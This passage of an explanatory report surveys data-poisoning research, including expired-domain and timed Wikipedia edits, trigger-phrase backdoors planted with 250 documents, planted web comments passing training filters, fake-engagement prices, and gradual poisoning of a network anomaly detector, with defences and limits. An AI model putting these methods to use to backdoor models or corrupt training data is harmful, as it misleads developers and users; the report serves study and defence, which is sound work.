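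The same articles can also reach a chatbot through retrieval. Li and colleagues asked four models which country various disputed territories belong to, and let them retrieve state media articles from the countries involved. The answers moved towards each country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. The models were fairly old, and the researchers have not repeated the test on newer ones.

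### A developer that removed the text

Tilde, a Latvian company, decided to filter out Russian state propaganda before training TildeOpen, its model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis and colleagues believe that no developer had done this before, though they would have no way to know if another company had done so without disclosing it.

They first blocked websites associated with disinformation, including the Pravda network and outlets under European Union sanctions. They describe blocking the sanctioned outlets as a legal obligation. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

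Bergmanis and colleagues justify this second step mainly by arguing that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war, so the surviving Russian-language text overrepresents the government's view. That argument does not depend on whether anyone is trying to manipulate AI. They also cite the Pravda network's estimated output and NewsGuard's audit, but both support the decision less strongly.

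A topic filter cannot distinguish propaganda from criticism of it. It would remove an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war along with an RT article defending the war. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance and public discussion, for instance from forums. The topic filter also covered only Russian, so propaganda in the other 33 languages could still get through if its site was not on their blocklists.

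Nobody knows yet whether the filtering worked. Bergmanis and colleagues have not tested the model for political bias and warn that it may still repeat Russian propaganda. Training a second model on the unfiltered data would be the clearest test, but training the first took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. It would take less computing to ask the finished model the same questions about the war in Russian and in Latvian, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese and English.

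## Controlled experiments: how little planted data changes a model

Researchers who work with smaller systems routinely compare a model trained with the suspect data to one trained without it, which would have been costly for Tilde. In most of these experiments, though, they put the planted examples straight into the training set, while a real attacker would first have to find a way to get them there.

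### A dictionary sent as spam

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues tested what they called a dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends emails that each contain tens of thousands of different words. One version used all 98,568 words of an English dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. As with the planted "invoice" messages, the filter learns from correctly labelled spam, but this attack raises the spam scores of all these words at once.

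The researchers started with 10,000 training emails, half of them spam. After they added 101 attack emails (1% of the total) containing words from Usenet, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail. This attack did more damage than one using words from a dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use.

Robinson's formula, which SpamBayes uses to score words, helps explain why 1% is enough. Suppose "plumber" appears in 20 of 5,000 good messages and 10 of 5,000 spam messages, so its spam score is 33%. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages containing the word, it appears in 111 of 5,101 and its score rises to 84%. A common word such as "please", found in 1,000 good messages and 500 spam ones, also starts at 33% but rises only to 37%. SpamBayes classifies each email using the words with the most extreme scores, up to 150 of them, so the less common words in an ordinary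 message about a leaking pipe can send it to the junk folder.

The 1% figure understates the attack because it counts emails rather than words. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Even at 1%, then, the attacker had supplied most of the text the filter learned from. Limiting the length of training emails would have made the attack much harder.

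The researchers also tested the targeted attack, in which a contractor tries to block a competitor's bid. With 300 attack emails and a mailbox of 5,000 emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target email changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. The 60% figure is rough because there were only 20 targets.

One defence trained a small filter with and without each new email and rejected any email that made the filter noticeably worse. In a first test it caught every dictionary email and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not recognise the targeted attack, because the damage falls on an email that has not arrived yet. It also tests each email separately, so it might miss gradual poisoning. A second defence adjusted the scores at which the filter classifies a message as spam. This kept good mail out of the junk folder, but the filter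 marked almost all spam as "unsure".

### Expired domains and well-timed edits

A spammer can count on spam reaching the victim's filter, but someone who wants to poison a model trained on the web can't be sure their data will end up in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues observed that hundreds of papers had assumed an attacker could get data in, and they looked for ways to do it.

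Their first method exploits how people share large image collections. To avoid copyright and storage problems, the publisher releases only a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. By then, some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the listed address. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, or some 40,000 pictures.

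To check whether developers were still downloading the pictures, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten collections and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images, so nobody's data was affected.

The researchers tested the attack on their own model by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their copy of LAION-400M. The attack made the model put a chosen image in the wrong category 60% of the time. Another version, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable, worked more than 90% of the time. The attacker could not change the captions, so the researchers had to find expired domains whose pictures already had captions that suited the attack.

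Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that anyone had already used the method. In one collection, they found a single domain whose new owner had replaced the images. The owner was a speculator who showed an advertisement in place of each one. They also checked several thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. The search covered only two collections, but it is one of the few that have looked for such an attack.

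The second method targets Wikipedia, where volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Developers train on complete copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The copying software works through the articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An edit made shortly before that moment stays in the copy permanently, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site.

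The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. For the 35 other languages they examined, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They calculated these figures from old editing records and changed no articles themselves. The estimates also leave out the blocks and limits that would stop anyone from vandalising Wikipedia on that scale, so an attacker could more realistically aim for a few hundred edits.

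Both weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. The publisher of an image list can include a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that a developer's software rejects any picture that has changed. Six of the collections now do this. But many pictures change for harmless reasons. Of 2.9 million pictures from a 2018 collection that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, so a strict check would reject the other 1.8 million. Three collections published after the first version of the paper still came without fingerprints. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day to include volunteers' corrections.

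Common Crawl is harder to protect. It has no trusted original to compare a page with, and no volunteers checking what website owners publish.

### 250 documents at every size

An attacker who can reach a model's training data still has to plant enough text to change the model. Researchers had usually expressed that amount as a percentage of the training data, and one earlier pretraining experiment used 0.1%. If the required percentage stays the same as training sets grow, the largest models are fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training text is far more than an attacker could realistically plant.

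Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns). As is usual, larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data and trained each combination of model size and document count three times. Including extra runs with more or less clean text, they trained 72 models.

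The researchers tried to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each planted document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 planted documents, but generally failed with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled output, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in all the models given 250 or 500 documents.

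The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack required a fixed 0.0035% share of the training text, an attacker would need about 5,400 documents for the 13-billion-parameter model and more than 300,000 for a hypothetical model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If it instead requires a fixed number of documents, 250 would be enough for either model. A larger training set would then help the attacker, because it would include more pages that strangers can write on.

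Smaller tests supported this finding. The researchers took an existing model halfway through its pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and found that raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

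Timing made some difference. Models needed more planted examples to learn the behaviour when many of those examples fell in the same training step, perhaps because the behaviour has to appear in a certain number of separate steps. Long stretches of training on clean data also slowly weakened the German backdoor.

If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else on the web, no clean page trains the model to follow it with sensible text. A propagandist's false claim about a war, however, has to compete with every accurate page on the subject, so the result can't be applied directly to the roughly 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl.

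### When dilution fails, and when it should work

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of the small model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on these lists, it never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

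Their explanation is that the planted lists alone don't show the model whether the German tendency goes with the name or with the task of continuing a list. The clean lists involve the same task without the name or the tendency, so the model can link the tendency to the name. Some of the other experiments involved no German or hidden signals. In one, the researchers paired 600 outdated bird names with the name Michael, and adding 20,000 current bird names raised the share of answers to Michael that were in a 19th-century style from 8% to 72%.

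The effect still required a minimum number of planted examples. With only 100 outdated names, a second model reached just 7.7%. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the planted ones, and unrelated clean data weakened it. The experiments give a reason why ordinary pretraining data might fail to dilute an attack, but they don't show that it would strengthen one, because most text on the web is unrelated to any particular planted page.

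Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, approach the question mathematically. They work out how strong a trigger has to be, meaning how far it moves an input from normal ones, for an attack to succeed when a fraction π of one class of examples carries it. For a simple model that only adds up fixed features of its input,

required strength ∝ 1 ÷ √π

For a model that can learn a new feature, the square root becomes a fourth root:

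required strength ∝ 1 ÷ ∜π

If the clean data grows a hundredfold while the number of planted examples stays the same, the simple model needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the model that learns features needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. The trigger affects the simple model only through a small shift in the average of its data, but the model that learns features can develop a detector for the trigger itself. Learning features also lowered the required strength in tests with neural networks on small sets of images.

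This helps explain why large language models are easier to poison than older theory suggested, but it doesn't predict that a fixed number of documents is enough. If the trigger's strength stays the same, both formulas imply that poisoned documents must make up a minimum percentage of the training data, so 250 would eventually be too few as the training data grows. Either large language models learn in some way that this simplified model leaves out, or the experiments have not yet reached the size at which 250 documents stop working.

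The number of documents should matter less, and the percentage more, when the attacker wants to damage the whole model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage and did not measure backdoors. They trained language models with various shares of corrupted text and found that the models' perplexity on clean text rose approximately as

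damage ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share and C is a constant. In most smooth mathematical models the exponent a would be 2, so halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training.

To see how that could happen, Halder and colleagues solved a much simpler statistical model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. In one typical setting, the damage is proportional to the corrupted share (an exponent of 1) when every subject has plenty of clean examples, but to its square root (an exponent of 1/2) when each has only a few. Cutting the corrupted share to a hundredth therefore cuts the damage to a hundredth in the first case, but only to a tenth in the second. Where clean examples are scarce, a single corrupted one can outweigh them. A search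 tool is in a similar position in a data void, though this is only an analogy.

In both cases, the damage decreases as the corrupted share gets smaller. A fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share of a larger training set, so it should do less general harm. The fixed-number result is therefore most plausible for narrow behaviours, especially those tied to a trigger that never appears in clean text.

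### One comment through the filters

Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training set. Most of the rest come from ordinary websites, many of which let visitors post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment planted on one of these sites would end up in a training set.

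The researchers began with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the software that built Dolma 3. The first program extracts a page's main text and discards menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived it. Three filters then removed pages that were badly formed, not in English or of low quality. Together, the filters let through 5.5% of what was left after extraction.

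Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 planted pages into the training set, an attacker would therefore have to try to plant about 190,000 (250 ÷ 0.0013). The table shows what happens to those pages at each stage.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left, of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
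| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| The page passes the rules on form | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts would fail immediately because the page has nowhere to comment. The attacker would post about 6,500 comments, which an automated program could easily do. But this assumes that every site accepts the comment and keeps it until a crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on private copies of websites, so their estimate doesn't account for many of the comments that moderators and spam filters would remove.

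The three training-data filters did little to screen out the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, and they rejected most of these pages for reasons unrelated to the comment.

The target of 250 is also questionable because it comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long runs of gibberish, whereas a 37-word comment supplies much less planted text. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish, which stops the attack for which 250 documents are known to be enough, but it preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about brands and similar subjects.

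Advertisements did not work as a way to plant data. An advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites, but the advertisements load with JavaScript, so Common Crawl doesn't capture them, just as it didn't capture Glassbridge's articles.

### A preference that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues then tested whether planted comments could change a model's preferences without any trigger. They wrote short texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into the pretraining data of five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then compared the probability each model assigned to a sentence favouring one company with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the names swapped. A neutral model would score about 50%.

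When planted text made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model's score rose 19 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations and safety examples that contained no planted text. This left the largest model's score only 2.6 points above that of a clean model given the same fine-tuning. The smallest model kept more of its bias, 7.4 points of the original 18.6.

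Before fine-tuning, the amount of planted text predicted the shift much better than its share of the training data did, even without a trigger. Each model read about 40 tokens for every parameter, so the largest model read 20 times as much text as the smallest. About 260,000 planted tokens shifted the smallest model by 9.5 points. About 520,000 shifted the largest by 11.2 points, although they made up a share of its data only a tenth as large. With ten times as much planted text in each, the shifts were 18.6 and 18.7 points. The clean data probably contained few direct comparisons of these companies, however, so a more disputed subject might give a different result.

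The amount of planted text hardly affected the shift that remained after fine-tuning. With a hundredth as much planted text, the largest model's shift fell only from 2.6 points to 2.3. Shifts that small may be little more than noise, since the test used 20 questions for each pair of companies. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and answer, the largest model's shift disappeared.

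Some other planted behaviour has lasted better. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor can survive later training on clean data and grow stronger in larger models, though it weakens sharply when the planted share is very small. Ordinary fine-tuning repeatedly trains how a model answers everyday questions, but it may never affect a behaviour that appears only after an unusual trigger. This could explain why the preference for Boeing faded while some backdoors persist.

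### How far these models are from deployed ones

The largest model in the 250-document experiment has 13 billion parameters, 22 times as many as the smallest. Llama 3.1 405B, which DFRLab tested for traces of Russian propaganda, has 31 times as many as the largest, so applying the result to Llama means extrapolating across a wider range than the researchers measured. The companies behind the most popular chatbots don't publish the size of their models, so the same comparison can't be made for those.

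Some evidence suggests that a model's size alone does not protect it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer planted examples than one with 1.5 billion. The study was small, with at most three training runs for each number of planted examples, and the results for five examples varied widely between runs.

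Another large gap between the experiment and a real attack is the behaviour being planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than getting a system to leak data, and that success with the first doesn't prove 250 documents could achieve the second. The researchers who ran the experiment acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

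Developers also choose and clean their data in ways outsiders can't see. Graf and colleagues tested one public set of filters. A company that strips out comments before training would cut the chance of success from 0.13% to almost nothing.

### Finding the planted examples

A filter could be useful without catching every planted document. If it had removed 150 of 250 planted documents in the pretraining experiment, the remaining 100 would generally have been too few to work. It could also remove many harmless documents by mistake, since losing one in a thousand would hardly affect a model. An attacker could respond by planting 500 or 5,000 documents, but that would take more work and leave more to find.

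Recent tests suggest that even this modest standard is difficult to meet. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of filters on a collection of mathematics exercises with 100 planted examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most of the filters found none of the planted examples. The best missed more than half, and its F1 score, which combines how many planted examples a filter finds with how often its alarms are correct, was 0.378 out of 1. The researchers had even set the filters that look for unusual examples to flag 2% of the data, matching the planted share, which a real defender would not know. The planted examples contained nothing harmful or badly written, so there was little for the filters to detect.

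Another approach, *TraceGuard* (2026), filters collections of images and text by looking for features that planted samples share. The samples must share features that together push the model's training towards the attacker's goal, so a filter can look for these even if each sample seems normal.

The experiments by Clarke and colleagues show how such a search could go wrong. A developer might train a small test model on a suspicious batch of data to see what it learns. With the 5,000 number lists, that model would have answered every question in English, and the developer would have approved the batch. German answers would have appeared only when the developer trained a model on the lists and the clean data together.

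## What the attacks cost in money, skill and time

Security researchers tend to picture attackers of learning systems as patient. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) write that sophisticated adversaries "are patient and adapt their behaviors", for instance to avoid detection. A stronger claim is that such attacks need patience more than technology.

The recorded cases only partly support this. A BBC reporter needed 20 minutes and a web page to make chatbots repeat a lie, while some 4chan users spent more than 40 hours typing answers to reCAPTCHA puzzles without corrupting the service's data. An attack can also cost little money but take a lot of time or skill, so the three need to be considered separately.

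### The price of fake approval

The best figures on money come from researchers who bought fake engagement themselves. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has run such tests since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest one. The team set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms in the autumn of 2025, published 126 non-political posts, and then ordered engagement for those posts from commercial sellers.

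The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and the team identified 30,011 fake accounts behind them. The price of this engagement is uncertain. The main text puts it at €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item, but the summary gives €252 as the price of a separate test with paid advertisements, whose two parts cost €130 and €121. The engagement probably did not cost much more than €252, because the team's ten cryptocurrency payments to sellers came to only about $230.

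The platforms removed some of what the team had bought:

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement removed after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% (the report gives both) |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |

Removing an account often left its likes and comments in place. VKontakte, a Russian network, deleted nearly all the accounts but less than a third of the engagement. Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. A buyer who wants a high count on one post may not care whether the accounts are later deleted.

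Platforms are improving, though, and removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, compared with about 13% in 2024. Sellers also delivered more slowly, completing about 76.5% of orders within three days, down from 96%. User reports helped less. When the team reported a sample of the remaining accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested whether platforms would remove the engagement they bought, but did not measure whether it moved the posts up in anyone's feed. The low price of likes therefore does not show that influence is cheap. On X, €10 bought 156,000 fake views, which may not have reached any people. The team also ran advertisements from fake accounts and got 206,234 views for €130. Each view cost about ten times as much, but the platforms were showing these advertisements to their ordinary users.

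### What one more account costs

A fake account usually starts with a phone number, because most platforms text a code to each new user. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for their customers. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these sellers' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to the study behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

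The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. One verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo identification. It cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

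At the average price for verifying a TikTok account, verifying the 25,000 accounts allegedly used in Romania would have cost about $2,750. That is less than 1% of the $381,000 that one supporter of Călin Georgescu paid to TikTok users with their own audiences. If both figures are right, the campaign spent most of its money on paying these users.

A working account can cost more than the listed price of a verification, because some attempts fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If the first seller charged for failures, each working account would cost almost five times the listed price. Much of the difference in success rates came from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms recognise and block them, while a number from a physical card looks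 like any other customer's.

The researchers also looked at verification prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another's election without users noticing. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign needs local ones. This pattern fits the researchers' suspicion that influence operations were buying accounts, but they can't identify the buyers from prices alone.

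A country's rules seem mainly to affect sales of verifications for that country. By September 2025, after Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, sellers had stopped offering Russian verifications, but those operating from Russia still sold verifications for other countries. Britain outlawed SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge team hopes to use the index to measure the law's effect once the government implements it.

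The sellers appear to be fairly small businesses. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which traced the NATO centre's payments, found that one seller apparently based in Russia had received about $265,000 at a single cryptocurrency address over 26 months. Another, labelled as British, had received about $124,000 in 28 months. Both could have other addresses, so these are minimum figures. The unit could follow only four of the ten payments to one of the sellers, because payment companies mix their customers' money.

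The experiments whose costs are known were cheap. Researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of a large image collection, and two other researchers changed YouTube's suggestions with a $10-a-month service. But no outsider has seen the financial records of the Pravda network, the spammers who targeted Gmail or whoever doctored the antivirus files, and those efforts may have cost far more.

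### Ten years of invented Russian history

In June 2022, Chinese Wikipedia deleted most of the articles by an editor known as Zhemao, who had been inventing history there since 2010. This is the longest well-documented fabrication on a site that AI developers rely on, though Zhemao had no interest in attacking an AI system. Sixth Tone reported the case in *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*.

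Zhemao began with false stories about Heshen, a notoriously corrupt Qing dynasty official, and turned to Russia in 2012. She created 206 articles, contributed to hundreds more and wrote several million words. She invented a great silver mine at the real town of Kashin, worked by 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen. She also invented a long war for control of the mine between the principalities of Tver and Moscow, which were real rivals.

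She used at least four accounts to vouch for each other. In her profile, she claimed to be a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history, but in her apology she said she was a housewife with a high-school education. She explained that she wrote most of the fake articles to fill gaps left by her first ones, so she may never have planned to spend ten years on the hoax.

Yifan, a fantasy novelist looking for ideas, exposed her by checking the details in her articles. The Russian versions were shorter or did not exist, and a footnote on medieval mining led to a paper about automated mining in the 21st century. Anyone could have made these checks earlier, but few readers of Chinese Wikipedia knew the subject or had a reason to. The articles were long, dull and full of references, which made them look reliable.

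A hoax can last just as long without a patient author. In May 2005, someone using an Australian internet address added a two-sentence article to English Wikipedia about an invented Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens, probably a disguised form of the name Jared Owens. The person was active on the site for 11 minutes, and the article stayed up for almost ten years. It cited no sources, and no false accounts or other articles supported it. Obscurity seems to have protected both hoaxes, and Zhemao's patience mainly allowed her to produce more text.

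For AI developers, the important factor is how long the text was available. Copies of Chinese Wikipedia made before the clean-up contain Zhemao's articles, and a developer who trained on one would have had no warning. An attacker who times an edit to reach a Wikipedia copy before volunteers undo it has to act within minutes, whereas a false article that nobody questions gets into copy after copy. It is not known whether any model learned about the mine, and Wikipedia's notice warned only that the false information might have spread to other platforms.

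### A slow dose and a sudden one

Patience can also help an attacker whose target checks its training data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested this in *ANTIDOTE* on a detector that an internet provider can use to notice denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a victim with traffic. Their attacker wanted to send a flood across the provider's network without setting off the alarm, and prepared by sending harmless extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route.

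Every five minutes, the detector measures the traffic on all the network's links and splits the measurements into two parts:

measured traffic = normal pattern + residual

The detector learns the normal pattern of traffic using principal component analysis, a method that finds the few directions in which the training data vary most. It raises an alarm if the squared size of the residual, the part of the traffic outside those directions, exceeds a threshold. Traffic that varies along those directions therefore looks normal, however large the variation.

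Suppose a network has two links and the detector keeps only one direction of variation. Traffic varies a lot on link A and hardly at all on link B, so the detector learns to accept swings on A, and a flood on B falls almost entirely outside what it accepts. An attacker then sends bursts of chaff over B for a week, until traffic there varies more than on A. After retraining, the detector accepts swings on B and misses the flood. It would also raise alarms about ordinary traffic on A, which might give the attack away.

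The researchers used data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. They then let the attacker add chaff for one week, with more when the link was already busy. When this raised average traffic along the route by 10%, the detector missed 28% of floods. A year earlier, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) that about 4% more traffic was enough to double the miss rate.

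In the gradual version, called the Boiling Frog attack, the attacker added slightly more chaff each week. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding any measurements it had flagged. The small amount of chaff added first mostly escaped flagging and slightly shifted what the detector treated as normal, so the larger amount added next escaped too. When traffic along the route grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. A one-week attack needed about 18% more traffic to reach the same miss rate.

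Increasing the chaff faster worked sooner but was easier to notice. When the chaff grew by 15% a week, the detector missed more than 70% of floods after three weeks, but at first it rejected a fairly large share of the chaff. When the chaff grew by 5% a week or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of it each week.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a companion paper, describes this as a trade in which the attacker takes more time but sends much less chaff. How much less depends on how the increases are counted. If each 5% rise builds on the last, traffic ends up about 16% above its original level (1.05³ ≈ 1.16), only slightly below the 18% of the sudden attack. The clearer advantage is that traffic never jumps sharply in a single week.

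The comparison is also inexact because the researchers tested the one-week attack on real traffic but the gradual one on simulated traffic that stayed stable from week to week. The real data changed too much over six months for the detector to work consistently. The researchers argue that stable traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so a failure there is serious. On a real network, though, ordinary changes in traffic could hide the chaff or undo its effect.

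### The defence, and when waiting gets expensive

The researchers' defence, Antidote, measures variation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. The usual measure, the standard deviation, is very sensitive to extreme values. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Changing the 5 to 100 raises the standard deviation to 44 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. A few large bursts of chaff therefore have much less influence on what the detector learns. Antidote's alarm threshold also depends less on extreme values.

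In the one-week attacks, Antidote missed roughly half as many floods as the original detector at any given level of chaff, according to Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). Without poisoning, the two performed about equally well, so the provider would lose little by switching. Antidote still missed some floods, however, and an attacker could try again.

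A detector's memory also affects how far patience can take an attacker. Nelson describes a simpler detector that accepts anything within a fixed distance R of the average of past examples. An attacker can plant examples just inside the boundary, each of which pulls the average slightly in the desired direction. If the detector has n examples, keeps them all and receives no new honest ones, moving its average by a distance d takes about

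n × (e^(d/R) − 1)

planted examples. With 1,000 old examples, moving the average by one R takes about 1,700, but moving it by three takes about 19,000. Each step is smaller than the last, because the planted examples join a growing crowd. If honest examples keep arriving, the attacker needs still more. The network detector kept only the last week's data, so old clean traffic could not hold it back in this way.

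*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives mathematical limits on what a poisoning attack can achieve against this family of detectors under different conditions. A patient attacker therefore gains most against a system that discards old data quickly and doesn't compare new data with old. But a detector that never discards old data also adapts slowly to legitimate changes in the data.

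### What an attacker has to know

Besides taking time, the gradual attack required the attacker to know that the provider used this kind of detector, and to control either a router or customers' computers at the point where the traffic entered the network. Huang and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into three parts: the learning algorithm, the features it uses (such as words in an email or traffic on a link) and the data it trains on.

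Tay's attackers and the BBC reporter needed none of this. At the other extreme, whoever doctored the antivirus files had to work out how Microsoft's system turned fragments of code into signatures.

Many attacks fall between these extremes because one skilled person can equip many others. One organiser wrote the scripts that a thousand or more people ran against *Time*'s poll. Once the operators in Turkey discovered that Twitter kept counting deleted tweets, they could use the trick thousands of times.

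Detailed knowledge can also go out of date. Rubinstein and colleagues gave one imaginary attacker knowledge of all traffic on every link, including future traffic. By adding 10% to the traffic, this attacker got 38% of floods past the original detector, compared with 28% for the attacker who saw only one link. Nelson reports that the same plan was the least effective of those tested against Antidote, because the researchers had designed it for the original detector. An attacker who learned of the change could draw up a new plan, but would have to repeat the work.

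Attackers can also increasingly buy the skills they need. The NATO centre's team built a program that automatically registered accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, using commercial services that supplied phone codes, email addresses and solutions to the puzzles meant to stop bots. TikTok and YouTube did not require a puzzle. The same tools failed on Facebook and Bluesky, which immediately suspended the automatically created accounts.

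The team also connected ChatGPT and an image generator to a publishing service, and the combined system wrote, illustrated and posted material on every platform without further help. Some work that used to take many people, such as writing varied comments in several languages, now takes a spreadsheet and a few subscriptions. Cyabra, a company that analysed fake accounts for the centre's report, found that newer ones post less on their own pages and more under the posts of journalists and influencers. Of 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025, it classified 22% as fake. It used a proprietary system, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure.

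The claim about patience fits the network experiment well, but even there the attacker needed access first. In other cases, attackers more often succeeded because a single action by a stranger took effect immediately. Reverse engineering mattered when the target combined several checks or its workings were hidden. This took patience as well as skill, because the attacker had to probe the system repeatedly to learn how it behaved.

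### The main cases side by side

| Case | Preparation time | People | Tools | Cost | Effect and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, 2009 | About two weeks | About a dozen organisers; number of typists unknown | False answers typed by hand | Unknown | None on the service's data |
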